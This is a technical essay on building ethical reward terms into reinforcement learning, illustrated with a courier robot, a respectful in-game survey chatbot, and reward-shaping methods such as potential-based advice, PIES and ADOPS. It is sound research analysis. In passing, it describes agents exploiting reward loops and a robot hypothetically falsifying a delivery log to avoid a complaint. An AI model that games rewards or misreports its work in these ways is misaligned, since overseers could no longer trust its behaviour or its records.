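At a weight of 0.71, however, the ethical policy is worth 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the guarantee as taking effect once the agent has learned a policy close enough to the optimal one. In this game, that means a policy whose value is within about 0.012 of the optimum. A table of Q-values on a tiny grid can be that accurate, but a neural network in a larger world may well not be, so a designer who expects an imperfect learner has reason to leave a wider margin.

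The 2022 paper uses the same game with ethical rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10. This divides the ethical values by ten and raises the threshold for the weight from 0.7 to 7, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose a weight of 7.1. For the learning experiment, however, they report a weight of 0.71 and a learned ethical value of 2.4, which match the old rewards. Presumably they ran the experiment with those rewards. With the new rewards and a weight of 0.71, the unethical policy would score 4.32 and the ethical one 0.76, so the agent would learn to throw garbage at its neighbour, and nothing in its training would reveal the error.

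### Does a sufficient weight always exist?

The main theorem states that it does, provided that the MDP is finite and has at least one ethical policy. The proof is short. Take any policy ρ that falls short of the best ethical value by some amount d. Each increase of 1 in the weight moves an ethical-optimal policy ahead of ρ by d, so ρ is worse once w exceeds

(V₀ of ρ − V₀ of the ethical-optimal policy) / d

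A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these numbers is the largest. With a weight above it, no unethical policy is optimal. Some policy always is, so it must be an ethical one. All ethical policies have the same ethical value, which leaves the task reward to decide among them, and the best of them is ethical-optimal by definition. (If a policy chooses at random, the argument still applies, because an optimal policy can only mix actions that are each optimal.)

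The proof depends on there being finitely many policies. Suppose instead that the robot can cut across the corner of the lawn by any width x, which gains it x, and the designer scores the damage as −x². With weight w on the ethical score, the net gain is x − wx², which is largest at x = 1/(2w). A heavier weight makes the robot cut a smaller corner, but no finite weight keeps it off the grass. The ratio in the proof is 1/x for each policy, which grows without bound as x shrinks. A flat penalty for touching the lawn would solve the problem, so in a continuous world the shape of the ethical score matters as well as its size.

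The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, or good estimates of them, because it computes the hull before any agent has learned anything. A designer who knows this much could compute the ethical-optimal policy directly, but may not control the agent that would use it. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, consider environments that other people use to train agents, with learning algorithms the designer doesn't know. Rodríguez Soto (2023) takes the same view in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, which also applies the method to an agent conducting surveys respectfully.

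### Searching for the weight by training

The exact calculation is infeasible in large environments. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extended the guarantee to several agents, but Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that the guarantee still relied on agents that see the whole state and learn an optimal policy. Their own method replaces the calculation with trial runs.

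Their environment is a gathering game with more than 10⁶⁴ states. Five agents pick apples, and each needs 40 to survive. An efficient agent succeeds in picking an apple 85% of the time and an inefficient one 15%, so the inefficient agents survive only if others leave apples in a donation box. Donating reduces an agent's task reward by 1. An agent that already has enough apples gets an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating one and −1 for taking one from the box.

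Mayoral-Macau and colleagues first trained a reference policy with a lexicographic algorithm, which ranks the ethical reward strictly above the task reward. They then looked for the smallest weight on the ethical reward at which ordinary training on the summed reward did about as well ethically as the reference policy. They started with the range 0 to 10, trained the agents with a weight of 5, and kept halving the range according to whether the result was ethical enough. Six training runs, averaging about 70 million steps each, narrowed the range to a width of less than 0.2.

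The search found a weight of 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient and about 1.72 when four were. The norm is the same in both cases, but the environments require different weights. In new training runs with these weights, all five agents survived in 100% of episodes in the first environment and 98% in the second, compared with 10% and 66% for agents trained without the ethical reward.

The search used a looser standard of success than the theorem. It accepted a weight if the agents' combined ethical return came within 4 of the reference policy's. The reference return was about 40 in one environment and 29 in the other, so a weight could pass with a shortfall of about 10% in the first or 14% in the second. The search also assumed that every weight above a sufficient one is sufficient too.

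The experiments give a reason not to set the ethical weight far above the threshold just to be safe, even though in theory any weight above it leads to the same optimal policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 and above reduced the agents' task returns and hardly improved their ethical returns. This is probably because small differences in task reward are hard for a learner to detect when the ethical reward is much larger.

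### When no policy is best on both counts

The theorem assumes that an ethical policy exists, meaning a single policy that is best on both norms and praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify this assumption with the maxim that ought implies can. The assumption is stronger than the maxim, because an agent may be able to obey every norm, or to do the most praiseworthy thing, but not both.

Suppose the neighbour's letterbox stands inside the garden, and the robot gets +2 for delivering the post there on its second move. Crossing the garden with the post now has an ethical value of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 and a task value of 9. Taking the street has an ethical value of 0 and a task value of 7.29. No policy is ethical, because the street is best on norms, the garden is best on praise, and no policy is best on both. Trespassing still maximises the summed reward, and raising the ethical weight increases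 its advantage. If the bonus were 1, the ethical value of trespassing would be −0.1, and the robot would stay out only for weights above 17.1.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that dividing the ethical reward into two parts prevents an agent from accumulating praise while it neglects norms. But the agent trains on the sum of the two parts, so the division only lets a designer detect the problem, by checking V_N and V_E separately. A much heavier weight on the normative part would keep this robot out of the garden. The 2021 conference paper starts with separate weights for the two parts, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then set them equal, arguing that this loses nothing, which is true only when an ethical policy exists.

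Norms can also conflict. Say the robot has broken a flowerpot and must ring the owner's bell to report it, but must not ring while her baby is asleep. If the baby is asleep when the robot reaches the gate, ringing violates one norm and moving on violates the other, and each violation carries a penalty of 1. The ethical term is therefore the same for both actions, whatever its weight. The task reward then determines the choice, and the robot moves on because ringing takes time.

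Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that the norms never contradict each other. They borrow Stuart Russell's argument that in a true moral dilemma there are good reasons for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That may be right about true dilemmas, but many conflicts have a fairly obvious answer (the flowerpot can wait until the baby wakes up), and a scheme that subtracts 1 for every violation cannot identify it.

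Chance creates a different difficulty, even with a single norm. Suppose that the street route carries a 1% risk that a passing van pushes the robot onto the lawn, that this counts as a violation but costs no time, and that the robot may also stay at its corner and deliver nothing. The value vectors are (9, −1) for the garden, (7.29, −0.01) for the street and (0, 0) for staying put. Only staying put avoids every violation, so only it is ethical by the definition. The algorithm therefore finds that w must exceed 729, and at that weight the robot never delivers the parcel. Any weight between 1.73 and 729 would send the robot by the street, which is presumably what both the company and the owner of the garden want, but a designer who chose such a weight would have to accept a small chance of trespass.

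## How can respect for a person be written as a reward term?

An ethical weight multiplies a score. For the courier, that score is −1 for moving into the garden, which is easy to write down because the garden has an edge. But the owner may mind less about her lawn than about the robot ignoring her request. The designer then has to decide what respect consists of and how to score it.

### Kinds of respect

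In "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect from recognition respect. Appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone, either as a person or for how they do something. Recognition respect means giving some fact about a person or thing appropriate consideration when deciding what to do. The courier could think the owner a poor gardener and still owe her recognition respect. An ethical term scores the agent's moves rather than its opinions, so it can only aim at recognition respect.

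Mordacci (2019), in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, accepts the distinction but finds the names misleading, since one has to recognise a merit before one can appraise it. He prefers to distinguish hierarchical respect, which responds to differences in rank, power or virtue, from egalitarian respect, which responds to the dignity that all persons share. A reward term based on hierarchical respect might deduct more points when the courier crosses the mayor's garden than when it crosses a cobbler's, while one based on egalitarian respect would deduct the same for both.

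*Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) collects many more kinds of respect that designers might aim for. The table applies six of them to the courier.

| Kind of respect | What the courier would do | What a score would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: heeding a stated preference or rule | Keep out because the owner asked | What she asked for |
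| Obstacle: managing something that stands in one's way | Keep out because she might complain | What a complaint would cost |
| Institutional: following social customs | Keep out because gardens are private | The local customs |
| Kantian: treating people as ends in themselves | Not use her merely as a means to a faster delivery | The reasons for the move |
| Care: responding to a particular person's needs | Hurry if the parcel holds her medicine | Her needs that day |
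| Ascribed agency: leaving people room to act for themselves | Ask before carrying the parcel indoors for her | Whether she wants help |

A robot trained on a penalty shows something closest to obstacle respect, since it keeps out only because entering would lower its return.

Care respect depends largely on how things turn out for the owner. Directive, Kantian and ascribed-agency respect concern how the robot treats her, which can be bad even when the outcome is good. Seymour and colleagues' examples include guiding a visually impaired person without asking. The person may arrive safely, but the guide has taken over something the person might have wanted to do alone. A score that counted safe arrivals would reward the guide anyway. Seymour and colleagues warn that systems which infer when to help tend to treat needing help as wanting it.

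These kinds of respect can also conflict. Suppose the owner refuses a parcel of medicine she needs. Under Kantian respect, the robot should take the parcel back, while under care respect it might be right to leave it anyway (though advocates of care respect do not favour paternalism as such). Choosing a weight for the penalty cannot resolve this conflict, because the designer must first decide which action to penalise.

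Whether an action is respectful also depends on the setting. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, propose judging a system by whether its treatment of people supports their need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued. Their examples include a fitness app that congratulates someone on taking no steps, and an assistant that interrupts an important activity. The same words might be welcome an hour later. In an MDP, the score E(s, a) can in principle reflect this because it can depend on the state, but the state has to include whatever makes the moment a bad one.

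A reward designer needs a system only to treat people respectfully, not to have a respectful attitude towards them. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between persons requires. Seymour and colleagues avoid this problem by treating respect as something enacted in behaviour, and Alberts and colleagues hold that how a person feels treated matters morally whether or not the system can intend offence.

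### Respect for autonomy as a logical condition

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give one part of respect an exact form, building on a 2018 paper by Hooker and Kim. They start from an action plan, which joins an action to the reasons for it. C ⇒ₐ A means that agent a regards the reasons C as justifying the action A. Agent a violates b's autonomy by adopting a plan that a is rationally bound to think inconsistent with an ethical plan of b's, unless b has given informed consent. The plans C₁ ⇒ₐ A₁ and C₂ ⇒_b A₂ are consistent when

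◇ₐP(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C₁ ∧ C₂)

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and □ₐ means "rationality requires a to believe that". The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". So the plans are consistent if a can rationally believe that both actions can happen together, or that the two sets of reasons cannot apply together.

The argument for the principle is that reasons hold for everyone, so anyone who overrides another person's plan for certain reasons must accept being overridden for the same reasons. Kim and colleagues argue that accepting this is a contradiction, because it amounts to deciding not to do what one decides to do.

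Their main example shows why the reasons for an action matter. A man plans to cross the street to a bus stop if no cars are coming, and steps out without noticing one. A woman passing by pulls him back. He can't cross while she holds him back, but his reason for crossing applies only when no car is coming, and her reason for stopping him applies only when one is. Because the two reasons can't both apply, she has used force without violating his autonomy.

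The courier robot fails the same test. The owner plans to keep strangers off her lawn, and the robot plans to cross it whenever that is quicker. Both sets of reasons apply, only one plan can succeed, and she has not consented. The result of the test does not depend on the parcel's value, whereas the penalty sufficient to keep the robot off the lawn rose tenfold when that value rose from 10 to 100.

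Probabilities also have almost no effect on the test's result. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely. Braking might cause a crash, but it passes the test because the driver can rationally believe that it won't, "even if this improbable". Not braking fails because it is certain to kill or badly injure the pedestrian. By the same reasoning, the courier may take the street despite a 1% risk that a van pushes it onto the lawn, the risk that raised the required ethical weight above 729. But it may also take a street where the risk is 90%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a full account would have to deal with consent to risk.

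A designer could set E to −1 whenever the condition fails, but an MDP represents states and actions, not the agent's reasons for acting. If the state records that a child has fallen into the garden pond, the reward function can omit the penalty for entering. A robot that entered in the same state only to save time would get the same reward. Kim and colleagues accept rewarding behaviour that trainers already judge to be right, as parents do, but they deny that this is genuine ethical reasoning.

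### A survey agent that learns when to ask

Game developers usually survey players after a session, when players may have forgotten details and may find a long questionnaire tiring. Roselló-Marín, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-Game Surveys*, built a chatbot that asks questions during the game. They define respect as not hindering the player's engagement.

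The game is a three-level version of Pong, in which the player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. Menus appear at the start and between levels. The chatbot has 12 questions about topics such as enjoyment and usability. A rating counts as a valid answer. The player can also press "Skip", which discards the question, or "N/A", which lets the chatbot ask it again later. If the player ignores a question and keeps playing, the chatbot can't ask another.

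The state includes the level, whether the player is in a menu, whether the player is engaged, and whether the last answer was valid and how quickly it came. For this game, the designers treat a moving paddle as the sign of engagement. The agent can either Ask or Wait, and three functions reward it:

| Function | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward R₀ | 1 | It asks and gets a valid answer |
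| Normative reward R_N | −2 | It asks an engaged player, or gets an invalid or slow answer, or waits while the player is not engaged |
| Evaluative reward R_E | 1 | It asks a player who is not engaged and gets a quick, valid answer |

Each function gives 0 in all other cases.

Training on people would take too long, so a program simulates the player. It ignores 10% of questions during play and none in menus. Its chance of skipping a question is 30% during play, 60% in the starting menu and 5% in later menus. Its chance of pressing "N/A" is 100% in the starting menu and elsewhere halves with each level, from a base of 40% during play and 30% in menus. If the program makes these choices one after another and the first level counts as 1, a question during that level gets a valid answer with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, about 0.50. The probability is 0.95 × 0.85, about 0.81, in the menu that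 follows and zero in the starting menu.

Roselló-Marín and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 500 games. Using ethical embedding, they found that the weight had to exceed 0.49237, and they chose 0.5. They then trained one agent on the combined reward and another on R₀ alone, using Q-learning for 1,000 games with a discount factor of 0.7.

The agent with the respect term took longer to learn than the other agent. Once trained, it asked far fewer questions during play, asked most of its questions in menus, and got valid answers to a higher percentage of them. The results are shown in charts, with no percentages in the text. The journal version, *A Conversational Agent that Learns to be Aligned with the Moral Value of Respect* (Roselló Marín, Rodríguez Santiago and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the agent avoids disturbing the player while still gathering information.

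The required weight is positive, which implies that the most ethical policy earns less task reward than the runner-up in the calculation. It therefore gets fewer valid answers after discounting, even if a higher percentage of its answers are valid.

The higher percentage is also due in large part to the simulation, because its designers made the player answer less well during play. Suppose an agent with no ethical term lost 2 points for every question without a valid answer. A question during the first level would then be worth about −0.5 on average, and one in the next menu about 0.4. This agent would also have a reason to wait for the menus, simply to get more valid answers. The experiment shows that the combined reward can change the timing of the agent's questions, but it can't show whether a real player would feel more respected.

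### What the respect term rewards

With the weight at 0.5, each step brings the agent the following total.

| Player | What happens | Task reward | Weighted ethical reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Agent waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engaged | Agent asks, valid answer | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engaged | Agent asks, no valid answer | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Not engaged | Agent waits | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Not engaged | Agent asks, quick valid answer | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
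| Not engaged | Agent asks, slow valid answer | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Not engaged | Agent asks, no valid answer | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The oddest entry is the penalty for not questioning an idle player, which is as large as the penalty for interrupting an engaged one. Roselló-Marín and colleagues explain that moments of low engagement "should not be wasted". But staying silent while a player is in a menu wastes only the survey's opportunity to ask a question, and R₀ already rewards the agent for collecting answers. The penalty could help only those players who would have filled in the questionnaire afterwards, since questions answered during a lull shorten it.

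With the penalty, asking an idle player never gives a lower immediate reward than waiting, however unlikely a valid answer is. Without it, asking would be better than waiting only if the chance of a quick, valid answer were above 0.4. The agent would still have reason to ask in the later menus if answers came quickly, but it would not ask in the starting menu, where this player never gives a valid answer. With the penalty, the agent can't avoid a violation in the starting menu, because it loses 2 ethical points whether it asks or waits.

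The penalty may have a technical use, although Roselló-Marín and colleagues don't mention one. The theorem behind ethical embedding assumes that some policy is best on both norms and praise, and without the penalty no such policy would exist. An agent that never asked anything would break no norm, while an agent that asked in menus would earn praise but would sometimes get an invalid answer, which counts as a violation.

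Another weakness is that the term gives the least protection to the most obliging players. In the rows for the engaged player, a valid answer exactly offsets the weighted penalty for interrupting, so interrupting is worse than waiting only because the player might not give a valid answer. If a player always answered when interrupted, the agent would get 0 whether it interrupted or waited, and with a slightly lower weight it would gain by interrupting. A designer who knew that players were obliging could calculate a higher weight, but the weight of 0.5 comes from a simulated player who often refuses.

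### What engagement leaves out

Paddle movement is a rough sign of engagement even in Pong, and Roselló-Marín and colleagues recognise that other games would need other signs. A player who has positioned the paddle correctly and is watching the ball arrive counts as idle, so the agent loses points for not asking a question then. A better sensor would correct this mistake, but it would not show whether the player had agreed to a survey at all. Players would have given or refused consent earlier, so the state would have to include a record of their answer.

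The reward also omits the player's reasons. A player may skip a question because it is intrusive or because dinner is ready. The agent should apologize in the first case and pause in the second, but the normative reward is −2 in both, the same as for a slow answer. The agent can learn that players refuse more often at certain moments, but its reward does not distinguish a player who objects to the question from one who is asked at an inconvenient time.

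The player also cannot refuse the whole survey. "Skip" dismisses only one question, and if the player is idle a moment later, the agent is again penalised for waiting. Directive respect would require the agent to stop once the player had said no. The player can stop the questions only by leaving one unanswered, which the simulated player never does in menus because its designers assumed a cooperative player.

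Kim and colleagues' autonomy condition would classify these cases differently. A player can ignore a question and carry on with the rally, so an interruption during play may be consistent with the player's plan, even if it is tactless. But if the player plans to play without being surveyed, a question in a quiet menu is inconsistent with that plan, and the agent earns its highest reward for getting a quick answer there.

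A designer could repair part of this by recording in the state that the player has declined the survey, penalising every later question and dropping the penalty for waiting. With a penalty of 2 and no evaluative bonus, the weight would also have to be above 0.5 to make asking score lower than silence when a player always gives in after declining. At exactly 0.5, the agent gets 1 − 1 = 0 when such a player answers, the same as for keeping quiet. The designer also could not tell from the answers alone which players had given in and which had been willing all along.

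## What changes when the term depends on the agent's own actions?

The survey agent lost points for an action, asking a question at a bad moment. Many norms are also about actions. A norm against lying forbids asserting what one believes to be false, but it doesn't forbid every situation in which a falsehood exists. Suppose the courier robot logs delivery times, and one entry reads noon although the parcel came at one o'clock. The robot may have entered the wrong time to avoid a complaint, or its clock may have failed. The log looks the same in both cases, so a term that depends only on the log can't distinguish the lie from the clock failure.

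The shaping reward from a state potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), doesn't include the action, so the robot gets the same shaping reward for driving onto the lawn as for being pushed there by a van. A plain penalty on the state and action, F(s, a), can apply only when the robot drives there itself, and a large enough penalty changes the optimal policy.

### A potential for each action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. If the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and takes a′ next, the shaping reward for the first move is

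F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

In potential-based advice, the shaping term depends on the agent's own actions. The agent has to choose its next action before it can calculate the reward for its last one, so the reward depends on the policy it is following. An ethical term that Wu and Lin proposed in 2017 also depends on the agent's policy.

The sum along a run cancels as it does for state potentials:

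[γΦ(s₁, a₁) − Φ(s₀, a₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, a₂) − Φ(s₁, a₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀, a₀)

provided that the potential is zero where the run ends. The shaped Q-values are therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

Unlike a state potential, which subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, a potential that also depends on the action can subtract a different amount from each. The action with the highest shaped value may therefore not be the best one for the task. To recover the best action, the agent must add the potential back and choose the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

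Suppose the courier's designer wants to discourage trespassing and sets Φ(start, enter garden) = −5 and Φ = 0 for every other state-action pair. Entering the garden then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − (−5) = +5.

| Choice at the starting corner | Shaped value Q′ | With Φ added back |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the garden | 9 + 5 = 14 | 9 |
| Take the street | 7.29 | 7.29 |

Without the correction, the term encourages the robot to enter the garden, which it was meant to discourage. The correction restores the values to what they would be without the term, so the robot still trespasses.

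The sign reverses because of timing. Under any potential, the agent loses reward when it reaches a low value and gains reward when it leaves. Here the low value belongs to the choice to enter, so the agent loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on the move before it enters and gains 5 when it enters. At the starting corner there is no earlier move, so the agent only gains the 5.

A designer might try to exploit this by setting the potential to +5 and leaving out the correction. The robot then loses 5 for entering, which lowers the shaped value of entering to 4, and it takes the street. But this is weaker than a plain penalty of 5, because it discourages the forbidden step without discouraging the steps that lead to it. Say the robot starts at a depot with two exits, one into a lane that opens only onto the garden and the other to the street. The lane reaches the door in three moves, for a return of 8.1, and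 the street in five, for 6.56. A plain penalty of 5 for entering the garden lowers the lane's return to 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6, so the robot takes the street. Under the potential, the robot receives 4.5 for moving into the lane and loses 5 one move later, which is discounted to 4.5. These cancel, so the lane is still worth 8.1, and the robot takes it and then has to enter the garden.

Potential-based advice helps during learning if the agent applies the correction. Substituting the formula for F into the learning rule shows that the corrected score Q′ + Φ changes exactly as an ordinary Q-table would if it had started with Φ added. Wiewiora proved the same equivalence for state potentials, but here the starting values depend on the action as well. With Φ(start, enter garden) = −5 and an empty table, the robot scores entering at −5 and the street at 0, so it keeps out from its first run. This effect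 disappears once the robot has learned what the shortcut is worth.

### Turning a penalty into a potential

A suitable Φ can be awkward to work out because people usually state what they know about behaviour as actions to take or avoid. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues showed in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* how easily such advice gets lost when it is converted into a potential. An expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states might give both state-action pairs a potential of 1. If the action leads from the first state to the second, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement there. A penalty for driving across a lawn two squares wide could vanish in the same way.

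Their solution lets the designer write any reward R† and has the agent find the potential. Alongside its Q-table, the agent learns a second table Φ, with the designer's reward turned negative:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

Here β is the learning rate of the second table. The shaping reward is the potential difference between successive estimates, γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a), where t counts the steps of learning. Once Φ has settled, the bracket is zero on average, so

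γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a) on average

In other words, the shaping reward becomes the reward that the designer wrote. If R† is −5 for entering the garden, the potential of that choice settles at 5 and the robot loses 5 when it enters. The second table also records penalties further ahead. At the depot, the potential for taking the lane settles at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the move into the lane earns 0.9 × 5 − 4.5 = 0, and the robot no longer gets an advance payment. (For this argument to hold while both tables are changing, Harutyunyan and colleagues require the second to learn much faster than the first.)

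They also claimed that the conversion preserves the optimal policy and that the only bias left in the Q-values is Φ₀, the potential at the start of training. If so, an agent that starts the second table at zero does not need the correction.

The courier example shows that the two claims cannot both be true. If the shaping reward reproduces the penalty of 5, entering the garden is worth 4 and taking the street is worth 7.29. The best policy under the shaped reward therefore takes the street, whereas policy invariance would require it to take the garden.

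The experiments did not show the conflict. In one, the agent crossed a 20 × 20 grid to the opposite corner, and R† was 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly got worse with training because it found a loop where it could keep collecting the reward. With the conversion, the agent learned much faster than one without advice. In the other experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps and got 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side to which the pole leaned. The table gives the average number of steps in the last tenth of training. The discount factor affected the methods differently, so Harutyunyan and colleagues reported results with each method's best value and with a common value of 0.8.

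| Use of the advice | Best discount factor for each | Common discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Reward R† added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| R† used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Different advice: potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| R† converted by a second table | 9,982 | 8,662 |

These are good results for a method of speeding up learning. But the advice was sound in both tasks, so the tests could not show what happens when the advice conflicts with the task. The runs were also short, at 100 episodes, and the learning rate shrank over time.

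### The missing correction

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identified the mistake. The shaping terms cancel in the sum, except for the potential of the state-action pair where the sum begins. The 2015 proof began the sum at the first move of training, when the table of potentials was still zero, and then applied the result to every later choice. At step t, the agent's Q-values are biased by Φₜ, the current estimate of the potential, so the agent has to choose by Q′ + Φₜ to recover the policy that is optimal for the task. This correction raises the garden's value to 4 + 5 = 9, and the courier robot trespasses again.

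Their counterexample is a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal earns 1, the discount factor is 0.3, and a deliberately bad expert gives 1 for every move away from the goal. If the start is diagonally opposite the goal, an agent next to the goal can earn 1 by stepping in, but it can earn more by stepping back and returning indefinitely, for a total of 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10. Over 50 runs, the agent with the original conversion did not settle on the optimal policy, even with more exploration, while the agent with the corrected conversion did.

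However, when Behboudian and colleagues replaced the bad expert with one who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to a lag between the agent's Q-values and its potentials. The agent adds back the latest potential, but it learned its Q-values from rewards that used earlier ones. When the expert rewards good moves, the potential keeps falling during training, so the agent adds back too low a number and undervalues those moves.

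With a penalty, the same lag makes the forbidden move look better than it is. Suppose the courier's tables start at zero, α is 1 and β is 0.5. On its first run the robot happens to cross the garden. The potential for entering rises to 2.5, but the shaping reward for that move used the old potential, so that reward was 0 and the Q-value for entering is still 0. At the next start the robot scores entering at 0 + 2.5 and the street at 0, so the penalty leads it back into the garden. After the second crossing the score for entering is 10.25, above its true value of 9, and the excess then shrinks with every further crossing.

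Such lags are a risk whenever the reward changes during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* limits the classical guarantee to fixed potentials and treats how the speed of adaptation relates to the learner's stability as an open question.

### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). It leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses, which makes it a form of policy shaping. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the negated advice, as before, and takes the action with the largest

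Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The number ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, where C is a constant the designer picks. Once ξ reaches 0, the advice has no influence.

If the courier from the earlier example has a penalty of 5, C = 100 and estimates that are already accurate, the garden scores 9 − 5ξ and the street scores 7.29. The robot therefore avoids the garden while ξ is above 0.342. It takes the street for 66 runs and crosses the garden on the 67th. A penalty of 5,000 would only delay the first crossing until run 101, when ξ reaches 0.

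On the four-square grid, PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice, and the gain was clearer on the larger grid and the pole-balancing task. Part of this success depends on setting the speed of fading according to the quality of the advice, which a designer may not be able to do. Behboudian and colleagues used C = 5 for the bad expert and C = 50 for the good one on the small grid, but a designer who already knew that the advice was bad would be unlikely to use it.

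They call advice good if, for example, it rewards actions that are optimal under the task reward more often than it rewards other actions. By that standard, the garden owner's request is bad advice, and a designer who followed their practice would let it fade quickly.

### Correcting only what would change the choice

Fading has a drawback even when the shaping term has no moral purpose. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) study agents that need a novelty bonus to find any task reward. The researchers wanted to keep the bonus throughout training without changing the optimal policy.

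They start from the claim that potential-based methods are stricter than necessary. Those methods make the extra return the same for every action, but the optimal policy stays the same as long as the best actions remain tied with one another and ahead of the rest. For example, the courier's penalty of 1 did not change the optimal policy, because the garden stayed ahead by 8 to 7.29.

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) therefore intervenes only when the extra reward would reverse a preference. The agent keeps separate estimates of the return from the task and the return from shaping. Write V and Q for the task values, W for the expected shaping return from a state, and F for the shaping reward before any adjustment. For each move the method computes

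D = [V(s) + W(s)] − [Q(s, a) + F + γW(s′)]

This is the total value of the state minus the total value of the action. The method then adds to F

- min(0, D − ε), if Q(s, a) < V(s)
- max(0, D), if Q(s, a) ≥ V(s)

where ε is a tiny positive number. If an action is worse for the task, the first line lowers its shaping reward until its total is just below that of the state. If an action is at least as good for the task, the second line raises the shaping reward until the totals match.

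In the ideal version, V and Q are the optimal task values, and W(s) is the largest shaping return available to a policy that is optimal for the task. With a penalty of 5 for entering the garden, the starting corner has a task value of 9 and a shaping value of −5, for a total of 4. The street's total is 7.29, so D is −3.29, and the method adds a penalty of slightly more than 3.29 for taking the street. The garden is now worth 4 and the street just under 4, so the robot disobeys the owner and trespasses, even though it still loses 5 for doing so.

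The method starts adjusting an ethical term at the point where the term would start to change the robot's route. A penalty of 1 gives D = 8 − 7.29 = 0.71 for the street, so the method leaves the penalty unchanged. A penalty above 1.71 would make the robot switch routes, so the method cancels its effect. The method also restores ties that the penalty would break. Without discounting, both routes are worth 10 before the penalty, and the method would add back the whole penalty of 5 to keep the garden as good as the street.

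Nobody knows the optimal values in advance, so the practical version uses the values of the agent's current policy. Its proof also assumes that training never settles on an "unstable" policy. A policy is unstable if its action in one state can be replaced with a new action that is at least as good as the old one under the original policy and strictly better under the changed policy.

The courier's result depends on this assumption. If the robot currently takes the street, the method raises the value of entering the garden from 4 to 7.29, equal to the value of taking the street. If the robot currently crosses the garden, the street is strictly worse. Taking the street is therefore unstable, and the proof assumes that learning does not end there. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learner would try small changes to its policy and find the better one. But a robot that had stopped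 exploring might well stay on the street.

The experiments tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. Every agent used PPO and a novelty bonus called random network distillation. The comparison included PIES and two potential-based methods that cancel each bonus later, either at the end of the run or after a fixed delay.

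When the bonus was repaid at the end of the run, the agents learned to stand still and never scored. To cancel a bonus after n steps, the repayment has to be larger by a factor of 1/γⁿ, which is about 10¹⁹ over 4,500 steps with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Repayment after one step worked best of the delays tried, but it still did significantly worse than the unmodified bonus (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for its two versions).

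PIES reduced its weight on the bonus to zero by halfway through training. It did well at first, but its scores dropped sharply as the weight neared zero and never recovered. All versions of ADOPS clearly beat it, with 20 runs each. The best was a hybrid that left the bonus unadjusted at first and phased the adjustment in, because the value estimates are poor early in training. Only this hybrid's improvement over the unmodified bonus was statistically significant (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence given how many comparisons the paper makes. These results come from one game and one kind of bonus.

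### When the actions are words

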